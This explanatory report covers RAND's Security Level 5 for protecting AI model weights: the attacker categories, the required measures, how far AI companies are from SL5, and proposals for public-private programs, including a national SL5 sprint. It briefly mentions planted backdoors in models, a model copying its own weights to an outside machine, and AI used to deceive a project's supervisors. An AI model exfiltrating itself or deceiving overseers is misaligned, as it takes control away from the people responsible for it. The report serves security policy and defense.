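# Proposals for a public-private program to protect AI model weights at Security Level 5

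## What is Security Level 5, and how far from it are AI companies?

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels of protection for AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, defined the levels in May 2024. A company at SL5 could plausibly prevent the most capable states from stealing its models, even if one of them made the theft a top priority. No AI company appears to be near SL5. Several authors have since argued that companies will not reach it alone and have proposed that industry and the US government develop the means together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published one such proposal, for a national "sprint," in 2025.

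### What a thief gets

A large language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them little by little over a massive dataset until the model gives good answers. Two of the RAND researchers told SecurityWeek, "Everything it learns in this process is called model weight." The weights are stored as data, a few terabytes for a leading model in 2024, and anyone who can read that data can copy it.

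The argument for guarding model weights above everything else is that running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the report that introduced the five levels, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing such a model takes chips, data and training methods, but a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

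The thief then runs the model on private machines, where the developer cannot monitor or refuse requests. Thiergart (2025) adds in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that the thief can also remove the developer's safety training. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently.

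Weights are also easier to defend because they are large. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not a terabyte of weights. Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights directly, so a company can have them use the model through a restrictive interface. RAND therefore limited its security levels to the theft of weights. The levels don't cover the protection of source code and training data, or the misuse of a model through its public interface, though RAND acknowledges that all of these matter.

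### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable current models). From the interviews and published literature, they listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. Some are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software and exposed passwords. Others are espionage techniques, such as bribing an employee, planting a candidate in the hiring process, tampering with equipment before it arrives, or reading secrets from a machine's electrical signals. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. Heavy spending against one kind of attack does not stop the others, and a single open path can be enough for an attacker to succeed.

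The researchers also sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity," from OC1, the weakest, to OC5, the strongest. The experts then scored how likely a single operation in each category would be to succeed at each attack against an ordinary technology company with basic protections. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 percent. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, while bribery already scores 4 for OC3. The researchers assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker category scored above 1 on the attack it counters. They then adjusted the set of countermeasures at each level in further rounds with the experts.

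| Level | Matching attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
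| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The OC5 attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND specifies that they have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications networks. These advantages may matter more than the money. A state that has already paid to develop a way into widely used software can use it again at little extra cost, so RAND warns against judging a system by what it would cost to break into from scratch. The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful that they care about most. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both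 scales from 2024 as the basis for its own work, so these remain RAND's working definitions.

RAND is more careful about SL5 than about the levels below it. It says a system at SL1 through SL4 "can likely thwart" its matching attacker, but that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the top institutions. "Most" implies that some of these operations would succeed, and "plausibly be claimed" means that a competent person could defend the claim, not that it has been demonstrated. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads, uses stronger wording. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations," omitting both "most" and "claimed."

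RAND had reason to hedge, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others held that no system could be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks never come to light, so the public record cannot settle the disagreement. The analysis also mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government were prepared to act against it.

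### What a company would have to do

For each security level, RAND gives a benchmark listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. RAND says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 benchmark includes every measure from SL1 to SL4 and adds more, starting with isolation, for which RAND allows two arrangements.

One network is completely isolated, and RAND expects training and much of the research to happen there. Information rarely leaves it, and several people must review and approve each transfer. The storage media must be encrypted and too small to hold a hundredth of the weights, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month across all routes. At that rate, taking out a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. But in discussing limits at SL3, RAND notes that compressed copies of a model work decently and that parts of a model may be dangerous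 on their own, so it advises companies to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, someone could take out the same model in two months, so security depends heavily on the human review of each transfer.

The second arrangement relies on a device that RAND could not find in 2024. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key on request without outputting it. RAND proposes an equivalent for AI, a sealed unit that stores the weights, answers requests and permits limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but has no function that outputs the weights. RAND expects every model in production to run on such units. This reliance is the weakest point of the benchmark, because RAND says it avoided measures that need novel research, yet it calls for more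 research and development on the device and leaves many design questions open, such as how the units would share a model too large for any one of them. A year later, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a company could serve its models at all under SL5.

Around the isolated weights RAND places several further kinds of protection:

- Multiple armed guards protect the area at all times, nobody works on the system alone, and staff inspect the machines closely, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and bugs. They physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, wireless parts and USB ports. The protection as a whole should equal what the US government requires for Top Secret information in its most restricted compartments, though the company needs no formal accreditation.
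- Connections to the outside add noise and delays so that an attacker cannot infer secrets from timing, and the computation takes the same time whatever the weights are. For the most critical hardware, engineers supply formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.
- The company writes its own software or takes it from an extremely reliable source, and uses outside hardware only on the continuing recommendation of well-informed bodies such as the national security community.
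- A dedicated team hunts for unknown flaws in the company's systems. Senior officials and people with access to sensitive material receive physical protection and counterintelligence support, so that an adversary finds it harder to threaten or extort them.
- The company maintains eight independent layers of security. Each must be good enough, in the team's judgment, to hold if all the others fail.

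Some of these rules would make daily work much harder. If someone loses a key, the data it protects are lost too, because RAND permits no recovery system. If a production model goes down, staff can't plug an outside device into the isolated network, even when that would be the quickest repair, so the model stays down longer. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which place a heavy burden on productivity and company culture.

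### RAND's "five years"

In its summary, RAND writes that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)." Secondary accounts cite this as RAND's estimate of the time to SL5, but RAND gives five years only as an example. The summary includes no calculation or starting date for it, and the concluding chapter says only that some of the efforts may require years. RAND therefore did not forecast SL5 for 2029, a date reached by counting five years from May 2024. In the same sentence, RAND doubts that the work will happen unless somebody actively asks for it. If nobody has, the five years might not have begun. Other authors have given shorter timelines, based on their own assumptions.

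In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," and said that getting all the measures in place "will likely require assistance from the national security community." Judging by the benchmark, this is because a private company cannot readily find out which chip suppliers a foreign intelligence service has penetrated, or obtain the full specifications for handling Top Secret material, without help from the agencies that hold this information. RAND did not address what form that help should take, because it limited the report to what AI companies themselves can do.

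### Where the companies stand

No company has published an independent rating of its security on RAND's scale, so the levels given here are estimates. In 2024 RAND listed urgent priorities for securing weights, including moving all copies into a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It judged most of these priorities feasible within about a year and said that frontier companies had not yet comprehensively implemented them. Thiergart's own estimate in May 2025 was that most of these companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be doing some of SL4, and that some others were well behind.

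In the latest account, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. Two days before the report, the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

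*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser and one of the experts whom RAND thanked in 2024, said that the labs "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

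According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This admission is probably the best evidence cited here, since a company gains little by advertising such a gap. RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal gangs, so a company that cannot stop its more sophisticated insiders would be at about the level the two anonymous sources gave. If Thiergart's guess was also roughly right, the leading companies have moved up by one level at most since May 2025.

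Until 25 August 2026, anyone who placed a company at SL3 was using a benchmark that RAND had declined to call a standard. That day, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which sets out 262 security controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of such controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months.

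That work is substantial, but it only gets a company to Security Level 3. An OC5 attacker has 100 times the people and 1,000 times the budget of an OC3 attacker, and the 2024 benchmarks show how the defender's task grows as a result.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |
| Data leaving | Capped on some interfaces, e.g. at 1% of the weights' size per year | Capped by hardware on every connection, e.g. at 5% per year in total | At most 50 GB a month from an isolated network; otherwise sealed devices |
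| Government rules to match | Those for contractors holding sensitive unclassified information | Those for the most sensitive unclassified federal cloud systems | Those for Top Secret compartmented information |
| Main obstacle | Thorough execution of known practice | Special hardware, and data centers that standard cloud services probably cannot offer | Devices and supply chains that did not exist in 2024 |

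A company can reach SL3 largely by buying, configuring and enforcing things that already exist. From SL4 upward, RAND does not trust software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points and asks for protections built into the machines, which may mean setting up data centers differently. A year of diligent work on the 262 controls would not produce those protections. RAND generally advises companies to make one level work properly before paying for the next, but it makes an exception for companies that have to climb several levels within a few years. They may need to start on the measures with the longest lead times while still finishing the lower levels.

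## Why would government have to take part, and in what form?

The argument that companies will not reach SL5 alone has three parts. Companies would bear only some of the harm from a theft of their weights, so they spend too little on preventing one. A company that pays for much stronger security than its rivals falls behind them. And some of the expertise needed to stop a foreign intelligence service is in government. These problems need different remedies, so authors who accept all three still disagree about what government should do. Some describe a national AI project under federal supervision, while others ask for research money, common standards and help on request.

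### The company's loss and the country's loss

The Institute for Progress makes the economic argument most fully, in the last part of *Compute in America*, its series on AI data centers. If an adversary stole a powerful model and misused it, the damage would extend to national security and public safety as well as the company's business. The think tank argues that companies underinvest in security because they would bear only part of the harm, and it calls this a market failure.

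Suppose, for illustration, that a $3 billion security program would cut the chance of a theft from 60 percent to 10 percent, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the rest of the country $20 billion. The company would decline to fund the program because its expected savings are only $1 billion. The expected savings for the country as a whole, including the company, are $11 billion.

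Companies want to protect their property, but Kraprayoon (2025) expects them to neglect work that takes years and earns nothing in the short term, such as defending AI infrastructure against nation-states. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, he accepts that they will fix failures that hurt their profits, especially visible ones that customers complain about. On this view, a company will pay to keep out criminals and competitors but stop well short of SL5.

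How much a company underinvests in security depends on what the thief does with the weights. A state that secretly runs a stolen model for its own hackers may never take a customer from the company. But *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, reports a different scenario described by national security professionals, in which China steals a nearly finished system, sabotages the American company's further work and gives the technology to its own leading firms. The company would then lose a great deal, so it would have a strong commercial reason to prevent the theft if it took the threat seriously. The market-failure argument is therefore right that companies invest too little in security, but nobody has measured the shortfall.

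### The price of being the only secure company

Even a company that wanted to pay for SL5 would have to consider its rivals. Many of the measures in RAND's benchmark slow research, and the Institute for Progress argues that American developers are in a race and that a company defending itself against China's best hackers risks falling behind. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris his guess that OpenAI's leaders knew China had probably penetrated the company, expected at most a mild penalty from the government for bad security, and feared losing the race far more. He said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and Harris and Harris note that others did not share his view. OpenAI told TIME that the study's claims about its security appeared outdated and that it had "a rigorous security program" under a committee of its board.

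A developer's own policy is better evidence of this problem. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment to the US government from a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, quotes Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks. In that policy, the company writes that its safeguards are effective for society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection," and that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do.

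Competition can also encourage better security. Kraprayoon points out that AI companies need good security to sell to large businesses and regulated industries, and METR notes that several developers have promised stronger protection as their models become more capable. Companies can cooperate without government, as they do in the SL5 Task Force, but a voluntary group can't make a reluctant rival adopt its standard, and customers are unlikely to demand protection against a billion-dollar intelligence operation. Kraprayoon adds that companies may fail to develop the technology together unless somebody makes clear that there will be demand for it.

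Harris and Harris argue that the race is partly an illusion. If China can copy whatever American companies build, the United States has no real lead to protect, and faster progress at home may help China first. That is a good reason for the country to put security before speed, but it does little to change the incentives of a company whose American rival is a few months behind. A rule or reward that applied to all the leading companies at once would change them, and government is the obvious source of either. This part of the argument does not require officials to design or run anything.

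### What the agencies know

In November 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris visited an AI data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator said he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, during which the $2 billion facility would be out of action. The brothers had not seen this threat in any widely cited assessment of data center security, and they thought it could be fixed for a few hundred thousand dollars. They conclude that hostile states have more advanced methods than data center owners and AI companies can know about.

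The visit also shows that an AI company could hire people with some of this knowledge, since the operators had left government service. It is much harder to hire someone who can legally share current intelligence about a foreign service's operations, or the classified standards for stopping an attacker who reads a computer's activity from its electromagnetic signals. Companies also lack the legal powers to investigate and disrupt foreign spies. METR writes that developers "may" be unable to withstand states without federal help. It suggests that agencies share counterintelligence and offer red-teaming, or authorized mock attacks, at the level of a nation-state.

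Government also has experience with hardware. Harris and Harris want data center components to come from supply chains as secure as those for fighter jets. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server and keeps running even when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips, and an attacker who controlled them would have privileged access to the servers. Harris and Harris propose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, support a secure replacement and that the government guarantee purchases of it. A single AI company would have little reason to create a new chip supplier for the whole industry.

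But government is weaker in some areas. Harris and Harris consider its security clearance process far too slow for an AI project and think well-chosen private firms could check people's backgrounds faster and better. Kraprayoon writes that much of the critical technical expertise is now in universities, startups and AI companies rather than traditional government laboratories. Government agencies may therefore need outside experts to build the defenses, even if they know how spies work.

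Government systems also have serious flaws. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He credited the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to the official, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and it had found certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, though that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

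The official's version is safer to rely on, because finding a flaw is only part of breaking in and Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. But even that version weakens the idea that companies could become secure by copying government practice. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires the same level of protection as Top Secret compartmented information, and if a commercial model can quickly find weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, following the government's rules may not be enough.

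The agencies may still have something to offer. They learned about the flaws by having a capable attacker test their own networks, which is one of the services that METR and others want them to provide to AI companies. But that attacker was a company's product, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives have told the government that the Mythos models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to the Associated Press. Companies may therefore soon be able to do more of this testing themselves. The strongest reason to involve government would then be its secret intelligence and legal authority, more than any general superiority in computer security.

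### Four forms of involvement

The proposals differ most in how much control they would take from the companies.

| Form | Who pays | Who controls the models | If a company declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project (Harris and Harris) | Investors for AI development; government for security, control of the AI and oversight | A public-private partnership, probably supervised by the Department of Energy | Depends on whether government nationalizes companies, hires them or offers incentives, which the authors leave open |
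| Special Compute Zones (Institute for Progress) | Companies for their security; government helps finance power plants and provides expert help | The companies | It goes without the faster permits and federal finance |
| Research funding (Kraprayoon) | Government for research; companies contribute computing credits and access to models | The companies | It misses early access to the results and shared rights in them |
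| Standards and assistance (METR) | Government for some research; other costs left open | The companies | Nothing at first; security could become mandatory for the most capable models |

**A national project.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a national AI project into wide discussion with his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. As Harris and Harris summarize the essay, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks, might well arrive before 2030. Alarming demonstrations, attacks or accidents would then alert the national security agencies to the danger, and the president would consider measures that seemed outrageous in 2024, from locking down the laboratories to nationalizing their research. In this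 summary, Aschenbrenner mainly predicts what government will do under pressure. A commission that advises Congress on China soon went further and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI.

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. TIME describes their study as neither for nor against launching one, but they do favor preparing for it. They urge the country to secure its existing AI laboratories whatever else it does, and warn that construction of a secure one-gigawatt data center might have to begin within months.

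They believe superintelligence would almost certainly need protection at SL5, and that the project would have to build new facilities to provide it. Several teams studying whether an existing data center could be upgraded to SL5 had tentatively concluded that it could not. The new sites would be far from cities, with servers kept away from the inner and outer walls to make their electromagnetic signals harder to pick up. The builders could start with a single AI chip or a group of eight, let experts attack it, and fix the flaws before building anything larger.

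The brothers also explain why protection against theft has to include protection against sabotage. If an attacker disables the secure site, the project must either stop or move its weights to a less secure one. A country that was not in a race could keep the weights in safe storage and wait, but one in a race would be tempted to move them.

Most of the specialists the brothers asked, including some in government, doubted that government could run frontier AI research day to day. The proposal therefore limits the supervising department to setting general direction and closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Government couldn't easily pay for everything either. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending, and a national project would cost significantly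 more than that each year. Investors would continue to finance AI development and receive profits from any models that the project could sell securely. Congress would pay for what investors have no reason to fund, preferably with money that does not expire at the end of the fiscal year.

This plan would address all three reasons for government involvement, but it goes well beyond protecting weights. Harris and Harris insist on active operations to delay China's AI work, which they accept could cause escalation. Someone can support SL5 without supporting a race to superintelligence or a sabotage campaign to win it.

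The Institute for Progress would leave AI development to companies. In selected regions, called **Special Compute Zones**, the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of AI chips that use at least five gigawatts, about 50 times as much as the largest cluster in early 2025. In return, the companies that build and use the clusters would commit to security against the most sophisticated attackers.

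Energy is useful for this bargain because companies need power quickly. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and one leading maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold out its production beyond 2030. A discount would hardly matter, since electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of the cost of running an AI data center. But a company that got power years earlier could accept losing some speed to security measures. Earlier power is the most direct answer to the problem of falling behind, because it would help the secure company in the same race.

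The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, provides a precedent for the conditions. Recipients must show how they will protect sensitive processes and research, and the Commerce Department can take money back if they break the terms. Deciding what to require is harder. The Institute for Progress lists existing federal standards, including those for defense contractors and for cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data. RAND places such rules at SL3 and SL4. The institute acknowledges that the standards do not fully defend against the most sophisticated attackers, and it would add new research and help from the intelligence agencies. Its later proposal for a national sprint divides such work among agencies.

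The trade also attracts only companies that need what government is offering. A developer that already has enough electric power could refuse, and others could build in the Persian Gulf, where governments offer cheap fuel and large investments. The Institute for Progress answers that sites in the United States have better engineers, stronger protection from intelligence agencies and less exposure to export controls on chips. Those are real advantages, but a company that builds in the United States gets them whether or not it accepts the security conditions.

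**Research funding.** Kraprayoon focuses on technology that companies are unlikely to develop by themselves. He proposes a consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, and government could use them for its own purposes. For a well-defined goal, such as a secure environment for training on a large cluster of chips, he suggests that government promise in advance to buy a working product. He thinks companies are waiting for demand, which this promise would provide.

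The only overall cost he gives is about $40 million a year for a fellowship program and the small grants its fellows would manage, with a possible pilot at $5 million to $10 million. That figure is not an estimate for SL5. Hardware and infrastructure security is one of his three research priorities, alongside understanding what AI models can do and managing large numbers of AI agents. He thinks agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money into this work.

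The plan places few demands on companies and would be easy to begin, but it does not require them to use the technology it funds. A company could help develop a secure device and then decide that installing it would slow its research too much. If competition is the main obstacle, research funding alone will not be enough.

METR proposes starting with voluntary help and leaves open the option of compelling companies to comply. Government would work with industry on common security practices, perhaps based on RAND's levels, and test the defenses of companies that ask. It would also fund research into the technology that is still missing. The most ambitious option is a joint effort with the large cloud companies to develop highly secure hardware and data centers.

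METR wants such a facility to be available even if most AI work never needs it. One use would be testing models adapted for nuclear weapons tasks. More generally, a developer whose weights are secure can still choose whether to publish a model, share it with trusted partners, keep it for internal use or wait. The developer loses that choice if someone steals the weights or if the model can copy them to an outside machine.

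METR proposes that, if models become dangerous enough, government consider security requirements that rise with their capabilities. The initial minimum would be enough to stop criminal groups and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, and stricter rules would follow when there was evidence of a national security risk. Starting lower makes sense because a legal duty to reach SL5 would be pointless before anyone knew how to do it. But the approach works only if officials recognize the danger early enough for companies to build the defenses. Until they do, the companies with the weakest security could ignore the program's offer.

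### The danger of concentrated power

A successful government project could give very few people control of the most powerful AI. Harris and Harris count this as a failure even if the project meets every other goal. A political appointee with a four-year term might gain more power than any previous leader, and could use the AI to deceive or get around the project's supervisors. Good security makes the problem worse, because it keeps the group with access small and limits what outsiders can learn about its decisions.

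One reply is that private companies pose the same danger. Researchers, founders and investors have privately raised concerns about the leaders of some AI laboratories, and a former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's board only pretended to oversee it. Some current employees disagreed. Leaving AI to companies does not guarantee against abuse, but that does not make a national project safer. Competing companies at least limit one another, and Harris and Harris would remove that limit by concentrating investment in a single project.

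They also argue that control by China's leader would be worse, since an American project could have public oversight and legal checks. This is a strong argument against leaving the weights unprotected, but a weaker one against having government help several companies protect their weights separately, which could also keep the models from China.

Harris and Harris's most useful reply is to design the checks before anyone needs them. They start from the nuclear chain of command and ask how many people should have to approve a major decision. Overseers would speak directly to researchers instead of relying on managers, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and the project would need a way to halt development after a serious security breach. Elected officials would have ultimate authority. But Harris and Harris concede that nobody has experience with such a system and that checks slow a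 project down. They also note that operators of nuclear weapons have only a few choices, while someone with a superintelligent AI could ask it to do almost anything.

The other three forms leave the weights with the companies, so they avoid the most extreme version of this danger, but they can still expand government power. To build Special Compute Zones quickly, the Institute for Progress would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in industry for national defense. The institute suggests that the law might let the government waive environmental reviews and override state restrictions, and that secrecy rules could keep project details from opponents who might otherwise sue. A security program on those terms would weaken some ordinary checks on the executive.

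Government can also put heavy pressure on an AI company without owning a stake in it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic thought the measures went further than the security concern justified. If the government also tested the company's defenses, screened its staff and inspected its hardware, officials would learn where those defenses were weakest. RAND designed its security levels mostly with foreign thieves in mind, so even a company that reached SL5 with federal help would have little assurance of protection from the US government.

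## What would the national sprint proposed in 2025 do?

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (August 2025) is the fullest plan for a government program devoted to SL5. Nevo called on the US government to work with industry over two to three years on the technology, staff protections and buildings that SL5 requires. He directs RAND's center on AI and security and was one of the RAND researchers behind the 2024 security levels. His essay is part of IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed AI projects that the institute thinks companies have too little incentive to pursue.

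Nevo wants the program to protect AI systems against the overwhelming majority of attackers. Against the most capable states, he wants the country only to have the means of protection ready in case it needs them. He is concerned about tampering as well as theft. A foreign state might plant a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling a model, and save it for a war without hurting the company's profits in the meantime. Tampering matters more as other systems come to depend on AI. Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. If someone has compromised that AI, relying on it makes these companies' software less secure.

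### Tools for later use

Nevo's aim, which he calls "optionality", is for the country to develop everything it needs to raise the security of AI systems quickly, up to SL5, without necessarily deploying all of it now. Government agencies could use the tools on models they receive from companies, or companies could use them directly. Officials could decide later whether to require their use, reward it or leave it voluntary.

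He says that optionality "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress," because most of the burden of SL5 comes from working under it. A company bears none of that burden when a government laboratory develops a tamper-resistant enclosure for AI chips. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a similar argument about AI regulation in general. Governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so if they wait until the risks are clear, they may have too little time. Preparing early costs taxpayers money, but Winter and Bullock think it has a negligible effect on innovation.

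The claim is sound for the research in Nevo's plan, but weaker for the parts that would affect companies immediately. Staff screening, code audits and regular mock attacks would all take up employees' time, and Nevo wants companies to fix the critical flaws that the attacks reveal. This burden is probably small compared with that of working at SL5.

The sprint would only postpone the larger burden, slower work, until someone switches on SL5, quite possibly in the middle of a race. The tools would make SL5 possible, but a company would still need a reason to adopt it before its competitors did.

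The tools also might not work in practice. Nevo sets a minimum of Technology Readiness Level 5 for hardware research, which means that developers have shown that the components work in a realistic test setting. Level 9 means that a system has worked in actual operation. He would prefer a higher level than 5, but the program could meet the minimum with a device that no customer had ever used. Such a device might resist tampering in the laboratory but slow the model unacceptably, or fail once a data center installed thousands of them.

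IFP later recognized this problem in equipment for checking how a data center uses its chips. It warned that test clusters and prize competitions would not necessarily show how the components fit together in a data center that runs the most advanced models at acceptable cost, so it recommended building a complete pilot data center. The same reasoning applies to SL5, because a gap between two well-made components may be enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

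Tools in storage also go out of date. AI companies keep replacing their chips and rewriting their software, so a defense designed for one generation of hardware may not work with the next. Somebody would have to keep adapting and retesting it until it was used. Staff would also need practice, or they would have to learn SL5's rules during an emergency.

Much of the work to reach SL5 is construction. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts the weights in enclaves on the isolated network. Each enclave is confined to a single facility and runs only the necessary software. The buildings have to follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for classified work. A company can't add all this to an ordinary data center in a few weeks, and RAND allows six to 12 months even for SL3.

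Nevo writes that defenders tend to adopt new tools slowly because they have to evaluate them, get approvals, coordinate with others and deploy them to critical systems. He offers this as a reason to act before attackers get ahead. It is also a reason to expect a long delay between deciding to use SL5 and being protected by it, during which a foreign state could copy the weights.

Optionality is better than having no tools, but it would be much more convincing if at least one site used all the tools every day, so that engineers found the faults and staff learned the routines before a crisis. Nevo's plan includes small working sites, and its success depends on them more than his general description of optionality suggests.

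### Fifteen tasks and many agencies

The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead the sprint. They would run an interagency process with the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The text of the essay on IFP's website gives two to three years as the period in which government needs this coordination, but this is not a promise that full-scale SL5 sites would be open by then.

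Nevo divides the work into five areas with 15 tasks. The agencies in the table include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the US standards agency.

| Area | Task | Responsible agency | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the software AI companies already use | NSA, with CISA | Techniques for finding flaws, shared with AI and cloud companies |
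| Software | Harden and rewrite code | DARPA | Tools that replace insecure parts and keep the software working |
| Software | Extend formal verification to frontier AI | DARPA | Methods that organizations without specialists can use |
| Hardware | Bring anti-tamper and emission-control technology into commercial products | Small-business research programs for funding; CISA or CAISI for testing | Licensed or released technology; permanent test sites |
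| Hardware | Develop secure components and clusters | NSF and DARPA, with companies | Technology at Readiness Level 5 or higher |
| Hardware | Map supply chains | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Tracking of each component from factory to use; a catalog of alternative suppliers |
| Hardware | Reduce supply-chain risks | None named | Possibly lists of trusted suppliers, domestic production and reserves |
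| Personnel | Screen staff with sensitive access | CISA, with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | A screening process; possibly changes to employment law |
| Personnel | Control and monitor access | CISA, with CAISI | Guidelines and technical support |
| Personnel | Protect staff from threats | None named | Procedures for reporting threats; possibly special protection |
| Facilities | Study feasibility | CAISI, Defense and Energy | Construction requirements, legal authorities and operating models |
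| Facilities | Build pilots | Defense or Energy | Small sites for inference |
| Facilities | Build full-scale sites | Defense or Energy, with Homeland Security and Commerce | Government-owned SL5 data centers |
| Integrated operations | Attack AI systems as a test | NSA, US Cyber Command and CIA | Quarterly exercises and rapid repairs |
| Integrated operations | Collect and share threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Regular and emergency reports; faster security clearances |

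Nevo says each task would be worthwhile on its own, so agencies needn't wait for the White House to set up the process. This makes the sprint easier to start, but it also means the government could publish guidelines and fund some research without ever getting to the expensive buildings that much of SL5 depends on.

The sprint would audit and rewrite the companies' software because their code can run to billions of lines, far more than anyone can check by hand. For the rewriting, Nevo would build on TRACTOR, a DARPA program for translating code from C, an old and widely used programming language, into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. DARPA also funds formal verification, and he wants a separate program for the most advanced AI systems.

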